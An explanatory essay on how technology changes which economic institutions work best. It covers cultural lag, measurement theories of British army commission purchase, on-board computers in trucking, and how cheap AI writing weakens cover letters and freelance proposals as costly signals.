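# How Economic Institutions Depend on Technology, and Whether AI Makes Existing Ones Counter-Productive

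## What it means for an institution to depend on technology

Economic institutions are lasting rules, together with the means of enforcing them, that govern how people produce, trade, own or decide. Examples include firms, property rights, hiring procedures, central planning and income taxes. Each deals with a practical problem, such as telling good workers from bad ones or keeping strangers off a field, and the size of the problem depends on the tools people have. When the tools change, an institution that once worked well can become a hindrance. Scholars have argued about this since the 1840s. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this debate more important in practice, because most current institutions took shape when only people could read, write and judge.

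A rice-growing village in the Philippines is a small-scale example of this pattern. *Social Science Knowledge and Institutional Innovation* (Ruttan 2002) summarises research by the economists Yujiro Hayami and Masao Kikuchi, who followed the village for about twenty years. Under the traditional contract, called *hunusan*, anyone who helped with harvesting and threshing received one-sixth of the rice. Irrigation made a second yearly crop possible from 1958, and farmers adopted high-yielding varieties in the late 1960s. Between 1956 and 1976, yearly output rose from 2.5 to 6.7 metric tons per hectare, so the one-sixth share grew from about 0.4 to 1.1 tons. Part of the increase paid for the work of a second harvest, but the share also came to exceed the value of an extra harvester's labour. By 1976, 83 per cent of the farmers had switched to a contract called *gamma*, which reserved harvest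 work for people who had already weeded the field without pay. At market wages, the harvesters' share was well above the value of harvesting alone but close to the combined value of harvesting and weeding.

Cheaper labour was a cause as well as new technology. Between 1966 and 1976 the number of households rose from 66 to 109 on almost the same cultivated area, and the number of landless labouring households from 20 to 54. Labour became cheaper while yields went up, and both changes made the one-sixth share look too generous. Evidence from a single village is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

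### Institutions, technologies and purposes

Economists do not agree on what an institution is. Nelson, in *What Makes an Economy Productive and Progressive?*, finds that some use the word for the basic rules of the game, others for governing structures such as a country's financial system, and others for customs. These differences matter when comparing studies. In 2004 the *Journal of Economic Growth* published one article that attributed differences in national income mainly to institutions, and another that attributed them to education instead. The first used "institutions" to mean property rights and the rule of law, while the second used it to mean democracy or autocracy. The definition at the start of this section includes the *hunusan* contract, patent law and the firm as a legal form, but excludes particular companies and habits that nobody enforces.

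Technology here means the known procedures and equipment for getting something done, together with what they cost. Nelson and Bhaven Sampat call this "physical" technology and compare it to a cake recipe. They call the way people divide and coordinate the work "social" technology. That usage is helpful for some purposes, but counting institutions as a kind of technology makes it partly true by definition that institutions depend on technology. AI is physical technology in this sense, even when it produces a letter or a legal opinion.

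An institution is counter-productive when, under the new technology, it serves its stated purpose worse than a feasible alternative would, or works against that purpose. This can happen even when the institution works as well as before, because an alternative has improved. In eighteenth-century England, for example, tenants under copyhold, a customary tenure, paid landlords a fixed rent, while new farming methods raised the rent that the same land could bring once enclosed.

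In other cases, technology shrinks the problem that an institution addresses. The American sociologist William Ogburn argued in 1922 that electing legislators by district suited a country of isolated places with their own interests. Railways, the post and the telegraph then reduced that isolation, though he granted that distance still mattered somewhat.

An old rule can also begin to do damage. Ogburn's example was American forestry, where unrestricted cutting had given a small population timber and farmland. After the Civil War, as railways and heavy industry spread, the same policy depleted the forests that supplied the timber, and the soil washed away. Delay does more harm here than when a better alternative has merely appeared, because each further year of cutting leaves less forest to save.

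Whether an institution has become counter-productive depends on whose interests are considered. *Hunusan* had become a bad bargain for the farmers who hired harvesters, but it was a good one for the harvesters, who had to weed as well under *gamma* to earn the same share. Ruttan replies that a higher harvest wage would have encouraged farmers to buy threshing machines, and labourers would have lost jobs. That may be right, but it is a conjecture about what would have happened in the village without *gamma*.

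In the same village, a land reform code of 1963 let tenants swap a share of the crop for a fixed rent, set at a quarter of the average yield of the previous three years. As yields rose, the rent fell behind what the land was worth. Some tenants then illegally sublet their plots, usually splitting the crop and the costs equally with the subtenant. The number of sublet plots rose from one in 1956 to sixteen in 1976. Landlords lost out under the code, but one of its aims was to break the political power of the landed elite, and a low rent was not a defect by that standard.

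Rulers or owners may therefore keep an institution that holds down total output because they profit from it, or push through a change mainly because it shifts income to them. English enclosure, for example, shifted income from farmers to landowners, whether or not it also raised harvests.

### A formal statement

Let V(i, θ) stand for the value that institution i yields under technology θ, for one stated purpose and one stated group of people. Institution i is technology-dependent, relative to an alternative j, if a change of technology from θ to θ′ reverses their ranking:

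V(i, θ) > V(j, θ), but V(j, θ′) > V(i, θ′).

A fall in the value of i is neither necessary nor sufficient for the ranking to reverse. If a new technology makes both institutions worse by the same amount, i is still the better choice. The ranking can also reverse while i improves. A farmer with 6.7 tons to divide was probably better off under *hunusan* than a farmer with 2.5 tons had been, but could still gain by switching to *gamma*. People who judge an institution by its own past record will miss cases like this.

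The notation also distinguishes three ways an institution i can become counter-productive. First, a rival j may improve until V(j) exceeds V(i). Second, the problem i addressed may disappear, in which case the relevant j is having no institution, and keeping i wastes its running costs. Third, i may become self-defeating, so that it would be worse than no institution even if it cost nothing to run.

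A reversed ranking does not yet make replacement worthwhile. Let S be the switching cost: everything lost in moving from one institution to another, including the cost of overcoming those who lose by the change. Replacement pays only if

V(j, θ′) − V(i, θ′) > S.

S was small in the Philippine village because farmers and labourers could agree on *gamma* among themselves, without a legislature. S is much larger for a tax system or a body of property law. Institutions are useful partly because people can rely on them when they plan, and replacing one upsets plans people made under the old rules.

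Whether to switch also depends on how long the new institution will remain the best available. If it brings a gain of g each year and stays the best for T years, then, ignoring interest, switching is worthwhile when g × T is greater than the switching cost, S. If switching costs as much as five years of gains, the new institution has to stay the best for more than five years. When one technology follows another quickly, T is short, and it can be sensible to keep an institution that everyone agrees is out of date. Ruttan argues that advances in social science reduce S by lowering the cost of institutional change, much as advances in natural science lower the cost of technical change.

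We can use the inequality to work out when a replacement would be worthwhile, and for whom. Whether it happens depends on the people who can decide, and they weigh their own gains and losses.

### Limits, favours or determines

Claims that institutions depend on technology vary in strength. The weakest is that technology limits which institutions are feasible. For example, no government can tax every wage without some way of recording wages. A stronger claim is that technology makes some institutions more valuable relative to others, while several remain workable. The reversal of ranking is a claim of this kind. The strongest claim is that technology determines institutions, so that only one arrangement can last under a given set of tools, whatever people believe or want.

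The best-known sentence in favour of the strongest claim is from Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847): "The hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord". The steam-mill, he added, gives you the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) asked what "gives" could mean and found two definite links. One is the kind of labour a technology needs. Hand production needed craftsmen, who could work at home and at varying hours, whereas steam needed less skilled operatives, who had to work at the factory for as long as the machinery ran. The other is supervision, since a factory requires a different chain of command from a master's workshop.

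Neither link determines who owns the factory. The Soviet Union had much the same technical base as older capitalist countries and called itself socialist, so Heilbroner concluded that Marx would have been nearer the truth had he written "industrial manager" rather than "industrial capitalist". He also passed on a warning against crediting machines too readily with social change. Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters, which counted against the engineers' claim that the typewriter had brought women into offices. Heilbroner settled on a "soft determinism", in which technology strongly shapes the organisation of work but leaves much of politics open. He expected the computer to bring the technician and the bureaucrat, but could not tell whether they would serve capitalist owners or a socialist state.

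The determinist argument also assumes that people are free to reorganise and expect to keep some of the gain. Understanding Society's *technological inevitability* (2008) lays out the argument's steps: a new technology opens up possibilities, people and organisations notice them, and then they invest to take advantage. The later steps depend on both conditions. Most technology is openly available, yet many countries make poor use of it. As the economic historian Douglass North remarks in *Transaction Costs Through Time*, "if technology was the whole answer all the world should be rich".

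This evidence supports the claims that technology limits which institutions are possible and favours some over others, but not the claim that it determines them. Even in the Philippine village, where farmers shared one climate and one set of seeds, 17 per cent had not adopted *gamma* by 1976. For technology to determine institutions, some further force would have to remove the alternatives, most likely economic or military competition between groups.

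AI has revived the old question. In 2026, Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* used as an example a video lecture by US senator Bernie Sanders, "AI could wipe out the working class". The lecture's title leaves open how much of the damage would come from the machines and how much from the rules about who owns them.

### The idea from Marx to North

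In 1847 Marx criticized economists for treating the institutions of their own day as natural and all earlier ones as artificial. He argued that economic categories are "historical and transitory products". Twelve years later, he developed this into a theory of change in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. In his view, property relations suit a certain stage of productive power and at first help it to grow. Later they hold it back and become its "fetters", and a period of social revolution begins. He also claimed that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces for which it has room. In the notation above, i survives until the ranking has reversed. Marx had no separate term for the switching cost, and later defenders of the theory, including the philosopher G. A. Cohen, had to explain why the better arrangement should win.

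The American economist Thorstein Veblen explained the link between technology and institutions mainly through habit. *Knowledge Economy and the Emergence of Less-hierarchical Organizational Structures* (Koloğlugil, 2023) summarises his view that new technical conditions create new habits of thought, which can develop into new institutions, while old institutions may persist after their technology is obsolete. Clarence Ayres, who followed Veblen, drew a starker contrast, arguing that technology advances by its own momentum and institutions resist it.

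Ogburn tried to measure this delay, which he called cultural lag. His main case was compensation for accidents at work. While tools were simple and injuries few, American courts could reasonably look for the person at fault and make that person pay. Machine industry multiplied the injuries, but the courts let employers escape liability if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's negligence. In New York in the first decade of the twentieth century, liability insurers paid out on about one reported injury in eight. The states then acted quickly, and by 1921, 42 of the 48 had laws that provided for payment without a lawsuit. Ogburn judged that the country had needed such laws by 1850–70 and had got them by about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. The states could have learned from Germany, which had a scheme in 1884.

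The end of that lag is well documented, but its beginning is a guess because nobody had counted industrial accidents in 1870. Ogburn applied a modern death rate of about one per thousand to the 3.5 million men then in industrial jobs, and judged that the resulting 3,500 deaths a year were enough to call for a new law. Critics attacked this reliance on judgement. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the concept lasted because it was useful to social scientists who wanted to take sides while looking impartial. The same objection applies to V(i, θ), because it depends on which purpose someone chooses to measure. Ogburn also came to accept that causation can run the other way. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* cites his example of early Buddhist India, where religion drove change in the rest of the culture.

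Economists later made the idea easier to measure by using transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, measuring what is exchanged and enforcing agreements. Ronald Coase drew attention to these costs in 1937, when he asked why firms exist. North used them to explain long-run history. He argued that combining science with industry in the later nineteenth century made huge gains possible, but only for societies willing to reorganise around specialised work and dealings between strangers. That reorganisation was expensive. Between 1900 and 1970, the number of production workers in the United States rose from 10 to 29 million, while the number of white-collar workers, most of whom arranged and checked transactions, rose from 5 to 38 million. North thought Marxists were right that new technology conflicts with old organisation, but wrong to blame capitalism, since any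 society that adopts the technology faces the same conflict. He found it ironic that economies built in Marx's name had failed because of this problem.

These costs are easier to examine one at a time than "technology" is as a whole. A new technology can reverse the ranking of two institutions by making it cheaper to measure quality or effort, or to produce the written work that people use to show ability and interest. It can change what owners spend on keeping others out, and what it costs to make and enforce a bargain. It can change how much scattered knowledge a single organisation can process, or make events happen faster than the rules can be adapted. It can also reduce the need for human labour, which is the basis of wages, much taxation and some of ordinary people's bargaining power.

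## Better measurement and the institutions it displaced

An employer often sees the result of someone's work but not the work itself. If an eighteenth-century warship came home without fighting, the Admiralty could not easily tell whether the captain had avoided the enemy or had lacked the wind to reach him. Paying captains by results would have rewarded luck as well as effort, while a flat salary would have given them no reason to risk their lives.

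Some simple algebra shows how much depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose that someone who tries hard produces good-looking results with probability p, and someone who shirks does so with probability q. Trying hard costs the worker c. Let B be the stake, meaning the difference between what the worker receives after good results and after bad ones. Trying hard is worthwhile only if

B × (p − q) ≥ c, or B ≥ c / (p − q).

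If luck matters so much that p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the stake must be at least five times the cost of the effort. If better instruments raise p to 0.95 and lower q to 0.05, a stake of about 1.1 times the cost is enough. Poor evidence therefore requires large stakes. It also makes those stakes unfair, because people who try hard in the first case still lose four times in ten.

A salaried employee usually has only the job to lose, which may be too little to ensure good work when effort is hard to measure. Under older institutions, people had more at stake. Owners bear the whole gain or loss from their work, so nobody has to judge their effort. Someone who buys an office risks capital, and someone bound by a code of honour risks their place in society. As measurement gets cheaper, the threat of dismissal or a modest bonus becomes enough. The older arrangements are then no longer needed to motivate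 people, but they still have the same drawbacks.

### Allen's account of the old British state

The economist Douglas Allen applied this reasoning to British government in *The Institutional Revolution* (2011). He argues that before the nineteenth century, weather, disease and slow travel affected results so strongly that rulers could seldom tell a bad servant from an unlucky one. Langlois's (2013) review essay, also titled *The Institutional Revolution*, identifies three ways of staffing the state in Allen's account. Under venal office, the holder bought or received a post and lived off the income it produced. Under patronage, a powerful person appointed someone he knew and judged that person's loyalty over many years. Under bureaucracy, superiors supervised salaried staff directly. Allen claims that bureaucracy became the best of the three only when industry had standardised goods and made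 communication cheaper. His earlier article, *Purchase, Patronage, and Professions*, dates the change in civil offices to the first half of the nineteenth century, when almost all of them became salaried posts.

Allen uses the same idea to explain several customs that now look wasteful. Aristocrats spent heavily on remote estates and on accomplishments such as dancing and Latin, which were worth little to anyone expelled from polite society. Allen calls these investments "hostage capital", because an official who cheated would lose their value. He interprets duelling as a test of whether a newcomer had really invested in honour. In the navy, the Articles of War required captains to engage the enemy, with no excuse for inaction, junior officers watched their superiors, and prize money rewarded captures. The navy executed Admiral John Byng for failing to do his utmost at the 1756 Battle of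 Minorca, the kind of penalty the formula predicts when evidence is poor. Allen also discusses privately run lighthouses and roads, which public bodies later took over.

### The purchase of army commissions

From the 1680s until 1871, officers in the British infantry and cavalry could buy their posts. By the nineteenth century, officers bought about three-quarters of new appointments, according to an essay by Slater. A young man paid a fixed price to become an ensign in the infantry or a cornet in the cavalry, and paid again at each step up to lieutenant-colonel, the rank that commanded a regiment. The army offered a vacancy first to the most senior officer in the rank below, then to the next in line, and to someone from another regiment only if none of them could pay. When an officer died, those below him moved up without paying. When an officer retired, he sold his commission and, in principle,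 recovered what he had spent. The price also served as a bond, which he forfeited for cowardice or desertion.

Allen's explanation, as Langlois sets it out, is that officers received a share of what the army captured, so a commission was an investment that paid off when they fought and won. Able men could expect a higher return than incompetent ones, so they had more reason to buy. Owning a commission also gave them a motive to pursue the enemy even when no superior was watching. At sea, the same incentive would have encouraged captains to chase merchant ships, which were easier prizes than warships. On land, Allen argues, commanders could see enough to enforce the ban on looting away from the battlefield. He thinks this is why the army sold commissions while the navy relied on patronage, strict rules and harsh punishment.

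The rules of purchase weakened this kind of selection. Because the price was fixed and candidates queued by seniority, an able candidate could not outbid a dull one ahead of him. Illegal extra payments, which officers called "over-regulation" money, brought back something like a market price. But according to Slater, these payments depended on the regiment's prestige. They also continued in peacetime, when there was little to capture. Buyers were evidently paying for social position as well as a chance of plunder.

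Slater argues instead that the system lasted because it was cheap and politically safe. Neither advantage depends on how hard it was to judge an officer's conduct. The cost of living rose fourfold between 1750 and 1850 while officers' pay hardly changed, so the army depended on men with private incomes. Such men had property to protect and were unlikely to turn against the established order. The Duke of Wellington defended purchase in 1833 partly because it let officers retire without costing the state a pension.

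The events that led to the abolition of purchase only partly support the measurement theory. Wellington introduced written examinations in 1849. In 1854 an official commission recommended choosing generals for fitness instead of seniority. During the Crimean War, army administration broke down and left soldiers without basic supplies in a severe winter. In March 1856 George de Lacy Evans, a general who had risen by merit, asked the House of Commons for an inquiry into ending purchase. The government investigated in 1856 and 1857 and abolished the system in 1871. Examinations are a form of measurement, but they test what a candidate knows beforehand, whereas according to Allen, purchase dealt with the difficulty of judging what an officer did in the field.

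The artillery and engineers fit the theory better. Their officers served in the same army and the same wars as those who bought their commissions, but they trained at a military academy and were promoted by seniority. Technical skill may have been easier to test than leadership. Putting rich amateurs in charge of the guns may also have been too risky.

Abolition also had a large switching cost, because every officer who had paid for his rank expected to sell it one day, often for more than the official price. The army could therefore have kept purchase long after it stopped being useful, so the date of abolition is weak evidence of when measurement improved.

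### Objections to the theory

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey made the sharpest criticism of Allen in *A Neo-Institutionalism of Measurement, Without Measurement* (2013). She found his account of naval prize money plausible but noted that he never estimated how much measurement had improved or how large its effects were. She tests size with a standard formula, in which the national gain equals an activity's share of national income multiplied by the percentage improvement in that activity. In an invented example, if the state accounted for 10 per cent of the economy and reform made it 20 per cent more efficient, national income would rise by 2 per cent. By comparison, income per head in the richest countries has grown by a factor of 30 or more since 1800. McCloskey adds that Chicago was the world's fastest-growing city between 1870 and 1900 under a notoriously corrupt system of patronage.

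She also doubts that measurement has become easier. A London merchant in 1700 could watch everyone in the warehouse, while managers at the department store Macy's had 166,000 employees to watch. Nobody can say what one extra ticket agent adds during a weather delay at an airport. European towns had had ringing church clocks since the thirteenth century, yet Allen attributes a change in relations between masters and servants between 1750 and 1850 to cheaper timepieces.

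Langlois admires the book more but thinks measurement explains too little of the change. He prefers to start with the growth of markets, and gives an example in which measurement was a result of the change. Farmers in the American Midwest once sold wheat in sacks, and buyers knew whose wheat was in each one. Railways and mechanical grain elevators made it much cheaper to ship wheat in bulk, but bulk shipping mixed the crops of many farmers and removed the old check on quality. Chicago's grain exchange then had to define standard grades and appoint inspectors. Measurement cost more under the new system, but the change was still worthwhile because handling the grain cost so much less.

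Langlois also points to imperial China, which chose officials by examination and supervised them through a bureaucracy, although its means of communication and measurement were no better than those of early modern Europe. If poor measurement had ruled out bureaucracy, the Chinese system could not have worked. Koyama (2012) raises a similar doubt about Allen's argument that owners could trace distinctive goods themselves, and that professional police became necessary when goods were standardised. Newspapers of the time carried many notices about stolen horses, which were distinctive goods.

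Allen (2013) replied in *In defence of the institutional revolution* that some of his critics had not fully understood his Coasean approach, and that most of their historical objections failed. McCloskey's arithmetic is a strong argument against the claim that better measurement was the cause of modern wealth. It does not count against the narrower claim that difficulty of measurement shaped the army and navy, since an institution can suit its purpose well without making a country rich. Her point about Macy's is also less damaging than it looks, because a large shop that cannot watch all its staff can still count the sales at every till.

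The Chinese case is harder to answer, and it suggests that poor measurement favoured purchase and patronage without making them necessary. Even this weaker claim needs a record of when a measuring device arrived, who used it, and what happened to their contracts, and Allen does not supply one.

### On-board computers in American trucking

Long-distance truck drivers work out of their company's sight, and until the late 1980s American trucking companies knew little beyond whether a truck had arrived on time. A driver could speed, take a long break and still meet the schedule, but speeding used more fuel and put more wear on the truck. Drivers who own their trucks, known as owner-operators, pay for the extra fuel and wear themselves.

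Ownership also brings residual control rights, the rights to decide how an asset is used in any situation the contract does not cover. In trucking, these rights matter most for the return trip. Dispatchers, who assign trucks to loads, usually look for a return load after the truck has left, so the contract cannot specify it. A company can order the driver of its own truck to take the load, but an owner-operator can refuse and drive away. Dispatchers may then give up on urgent loads, drivers may spend time looking for alternatives to strengthen their bargaining position, and both may waste time haggling.

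The cheapest on-board computer, a trip recorder, cost about $500 in 1992 and logged speed, acceleration, idling and fuel use. It let companies check for careful driving and reward it. The invented figures below show how this could reverse a company's choice between an owner-operator and an employee. Assume a recorder costs $200 a year over its life and removes three-quarters of the loss from careless driving.

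| Yearly cost per truck | Long haul with return load | Medium haul with return load | Long haul, no return load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-operator: loss from bargaining | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Employee, no recorder: loss from careless driving | $6,000 | $2,500 | $6,000 |
| Employee with recorder: remaining loss plus recorder | $1,700 | $825 | $1,700 |
| Cheaper arrangement before | Owner-operator | Employee | Owner-operator |
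| Cheaper arrangement after | Employee | Employee | Owner-operator |

Only the first truck changes owners. Its owner-operator is as productive as before, but employment has improved and now costs $2,300 a year less than owner-operation. A one-time cost of $5,000 to change ownership would be recovered in a little over two years. The calculation leaves out any benefit the driver got from the old freedom, such as a longer rest or time with friends, and a company may have to pay higher wages to make up for its loss.

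Baker and Hubbard, in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, tested this reasoning on US Census Bureau surveys of truck owners. The surveys covered 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987, when hardly any had on-board computers, and 35,204 in 1992. Over those five years, the share driven by their owners fell by about 30 per cent.

| Usual distance from base | Driven by owner, 1987 | Driven by owner, 1992 |
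|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50–200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All trucks | 14.6% | 10.1% |

In both years, owners drove a larger share of long-haul trucks than of shorter-haul ones, as we would expect if ownership mattered most where drivers had the most room to make up time. But the totals do not show that computers caused the decline, because owner-operators declined proportionally most on short hauls, where the fewest trucks had computers.

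Baker and Hubbard therefore divided the trucks into narrow segments, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans based in California. They asked whether owner-operators declined most in the segments where computers spread fastest. Comparing changes within segments removes the effect of any differences between them that stayed constant over the five years. In the 426 segments with both kinds of driver in both years, an increase in the share of trucks with computers from zero to 20 per cent was associated with an 8 per cent fall in the owner-operator share. The fall was 15 per cent for long hauls. As in the last column of the invented example, computers reduced driver ownership less in segments whose trailers rarely carry return loads, such as logging trailers.

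Some other change in a segment might have encouraged both computers and company ownership. To check for this, Baker and Hubbard used the type of cargo to predict which segments would adopt computers. Firms carrying petroleum or chemicals, for example, had an extra reason to adopt them because they could show the records to insurers. The cargo on the outward trip should not by itself have changed the bargaining over the return load. This method gave a larger effect. Taking the estimates together, they attribute between a quarter and a half of the decline in driver ownership to on-board computers.

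The difference between long and medium hauls is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The short-haul estimates have the wrong sign, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to grouping dissimilar short hauls together. A simpler statistical model applied to all 3,676 segments gives effects close to zero. Baker and Hubbard expected this because nearly half of those segments had no owner-operators in either year, so the number could not fall.

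Fuel economy can help show whether the computers changed how people drove. Trip recorders also help mechanics, so a truck with one might use less fuel whoever drives it. That benefit should be about the same for employees and owner-operators, so any additional gain among employees probably comes from more careful driving. On long hauls, company trucks with trip recorders went 0.29 miles further per gallon than company trucks without computers, while the gain for owner-operators was 0.13. The difference of 0.16 miles per gallon was about as large as the gain from an aerodynamic hood. With fuel at $1 a gallon, it would have saved $620 a year on a truck travelling 100,000 miles, more than the price of the recorder.

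The difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, because so few owner-operators had recorders. On medium and long hauls without computers, owner-operators did not get better mileage than employees, which does not fit the theory well. Perhaps companies already used owner-operators on the hauls where careless driving would have done the most damage, but the fuel data alone cannot confirm this.

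### Monitoring and coordination

A more expensive kind of on-board computer could also report a truck's location and exchange messages with the driver during a trip. These functions helped dispatchers find loads. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard studied how the two kinds of computer affected whether a business that ships goods uses its own trucks or hires a trucking company (a for-hire carrier).

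A business with its own trucks often wants drivers to unload, sort and store the goods as well. Drivers who do several jobs are hard to supervise. A driver can take too long unloading and then speed to the next stop, so the delay doesn't show up in arrival times. Trip recorders show how long the truck stood at each stop, which makes these mixed jobs easier to manage and gives shippers more reason to run their own trucks. Location tracking and messaging are more valuable to for-hire carriers, because they know many customers and gain directly from keeping their trucks full.

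The surveys for 1987, 1992 and 1997 match both predictions. Where the share of trucks with trip recorders was 20 percentage points higher, the share run by shippers increased by about 2 points more. Replacing trip recorders with the more advanced computers on 20 per cent of trucks was associated with a 3-point shift towards for-hire carriers. The effect of trip recorders was visible for packaged food and mixed goods, which drivers often handle, but not for cargo such as raw materials, which they rarely handle. This contrast is the best evidence that monitoring worked by changing what companies could ask drivers to do. When Baker and Hubbard tried to check for hidden causes, their estimates became too imprecise to separate the effects of monitoring from those of coordination.

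Baker and Hubbard find that information technology had opposing effects on the size of trucking firms. Using it for monitoring favoured larger, more integrated firms, while using it for coordination favoured outside carriers. Any forecast that treats information technology as a single force will miss this difference. Baker and Hubbard leave open whether the pattern holds in other industries.

### AI as a monitor

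The trucking results suggest what to look for with AI, but they cannot replace direct evidence of its effects at work. Baker and Hubbard thought similar changes were already under way in medicine, where insurers had become better at checking doctors' decisions and more doctors were becoming employees. They expected that better monitoring could also affect independent contractors in construction and perhaps lawyers. AI could bring such changes to office work, because a language model can go through every case note and sales call, while a supervisor has time for only a few. If people work for themselves mainly because nobody else could judge how carefully they work, easier assessment should favour employment. AI that finds customers and assigns jobs could have the opposite effect, as location tracking did in trucking, so the size of firms will depend on both uses of AI.

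Much also depends on whether the assessments are accurate. A trip recorder measures speed directly, but an AI system that grades legal advice has to judge its quality. If the system approves 60 per cent of careful work and 40 per cent of careless work, the stake must still be five times the cost of the effort, so the system has not solved the firm's problem. Partial measurement can even make matters worse. If a system records the length of each customer call but cannot tell whether the caller got help, staff have a reason to hurry.

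Better monitoring can either increase or reduce workers' freedom to use their own judgement. The Articles of War denied captains the choice of avoiding a battle because the Admiralty could not tell prudence from cowardice afterwards. An employer who can reliably review decisions after the event could replace fixed scripts with judgement, or could use the same technology to enforce the scripts more strictly. To find out which is happening, researchers would need records like those from trucking: which workplaces adopted AI monitoring and when, and how contracts and permitted decisions changed there compared with similar workplaces that did not adopt it.

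## Selection by written effort, and what cheap AI writing does to it

AI may make work easier to judge once someone has a job, but it has made written applications a less reliable way to choose people. Employers, universities and research funders ask applicants to write something before offering them a job, a place or a grant. The text gives information about the applicant, and the time it took to write also used to discourage people with little chance or little interest. A cover letter that dealt with the details of a vacancy showed that the applicant had at least read the advertisement. Similarly, a long letter of complaint suggested that the customer was seriously annoyed. Language models can now write such texts in seconds, so readers can no longer assume that a detailed letter took its sender much effort.

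Economists call this kind of writing a costly signal, an act that reveals ability or interest because it is easier for people with that ability or interest. The idea goes back to the American economist Michael Spence, who applied it to education in 1973.

### Spence's condition

Let B be the value of the better job, c₁ the cost of a good letter to an able applicant, and c₂ its cost to a less able one. The letter separates the two if

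c₁ < B < c₂.

Suppose the letter takes the able applicant one hour and the less able applicant three, and the better job is worth two hours of effort to either. The able applicant gains the equivalent of one hour by writing the letter, while the less able applicant would lose an hour and so does not write. An employer who gives the job to anyone with a good letter therefore gets able workers, even if nothing in the letter is useful in itself.

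Now suppose AI cuts the two writing times to one minute and three minutes. The able applicant is still three times as fast, but both times are far below two hours, so both people write. If half of all applicants are able, picking someone with a good letter is no better than picking at random. Nobody can safely stop writing, because an employer may take a missing letter as a lack of interest, so the custom can continue long after letters have stopped helping employers identify able applicants.

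The employer could ask for sixty times as much writing, so that the application again takes the more able applicant one hour and the less able one three. But this works only if the less able applicant is still slower when using AI. If the letter takes both of them one minute, no amount of extra writing will separate them.

Letters also sort people by interest. Suppose two equally able people each need an hour to write a letter, and one would spend up to ten hours applying for the job while the other would spend only half an hour. Only the more interested one applies. When a letter takes a minute, both apply, and they probably apply for many other jobs too. Employers therefore receive more applications, and each is less informative. But applicants save time, much of which used to produce nothing except the signal.

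### Freelance work before and after ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which received 2.7 million applications.

Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals on nine questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description and understood the aim of the task. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal scored nothing for it if the worker had sent almost the same text elsewhere. They rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores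 differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

They then estimated how much employers cared about the score, allowing for each applicant's price, reputation, country and speed in finding the job. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the average asking price was close to $150, a score one standard deviation higher helped a worker's chances as much as lowering the price by $25.67. For jobs posted after 26 March 2024, it was worth $14.85, about two-fifths less. The abstract's claim that employers would pay for tailoring before language models "but not after" overstates this result.

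| | Before ChatGPT | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (0–18) | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Average time from opening the job post to applying | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Price cut worth as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |

The later figure for applications per job covers the period from ChatGPT's release to July 2024, and the other later figures cover jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

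Even the old signal took little effort, under a minute and a half on average, but the time spent was informative. The same worker wrote better-tailored proposals when spending longer on them, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers paid for tailoring but not, as far as the data show, for general writing quality. That fits Spence's account better than the view that employers simply like good prose.

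In April 2023 the site launched its own tool for writing proposals. Proposals written with it scored 11.88 on average, and those that took longer to write scored lower. Among workers hired after March 2024, the time spent on a proposal, which employers can't see, still predicted a five-star result, but the proposal's score no longer did.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal completely by removing the proposals from a model of the pre-ChatGPT market. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had to rely more on price. Reputation, country and speed of applying helped employers little, because they explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

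The simulation probably overstates how much had changed by 2024. It treats proposals as worthless, when real employers still gave them more than half their old value, and it gives employers no new way to choose. It also implies more competition on price, but the share of jobs that went to the lowest bidder fell from 24 to 16 per cent. Those two shares are hard to compare, however, because the number of bids per job had doubled.

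In the simulation, wages fell by 5 per cent, but the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent. Employers gained slightly, because lower wages more than made up for weaker workers. If that is right, employers have little reason to pay for a better filter, and the able workers who would benefit most from one do not choose which filter is used.

### How a minority of AI letters devalued the rest

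*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the launch of the site's writing tool using 5.5 million applications from January to September 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. The paper measures tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between the letter and the job description.

Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. It also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 3.56 percentage points from a base of about 7 per cent. The callback estimate is imprecise, and the advantage faded after two months, perhaps because employers had learned to recognise the tool's style. Workers who had previously written generic letters improved the most.

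After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51 per cent, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79 per cent, though workers had used the tool for only 17 per cent of applications. A simple model by Cui and colleagues suggests how such limited use could weaken these correlations so much. In the model, AI adds A points to a letter's quality. An employer who sees a letter of quality h cannot tell whether AI helped, so the employer mentally subtracts A × g(h), where g(h) is the probability that a letter of that quality had help. If AI adds 4 points and there is a 30 per cent chance that the worker used it, the employer subtracts 1.2 points. Better letters are more likely to have had help, so employers discount the best letters most, including those that people wrote themselves.

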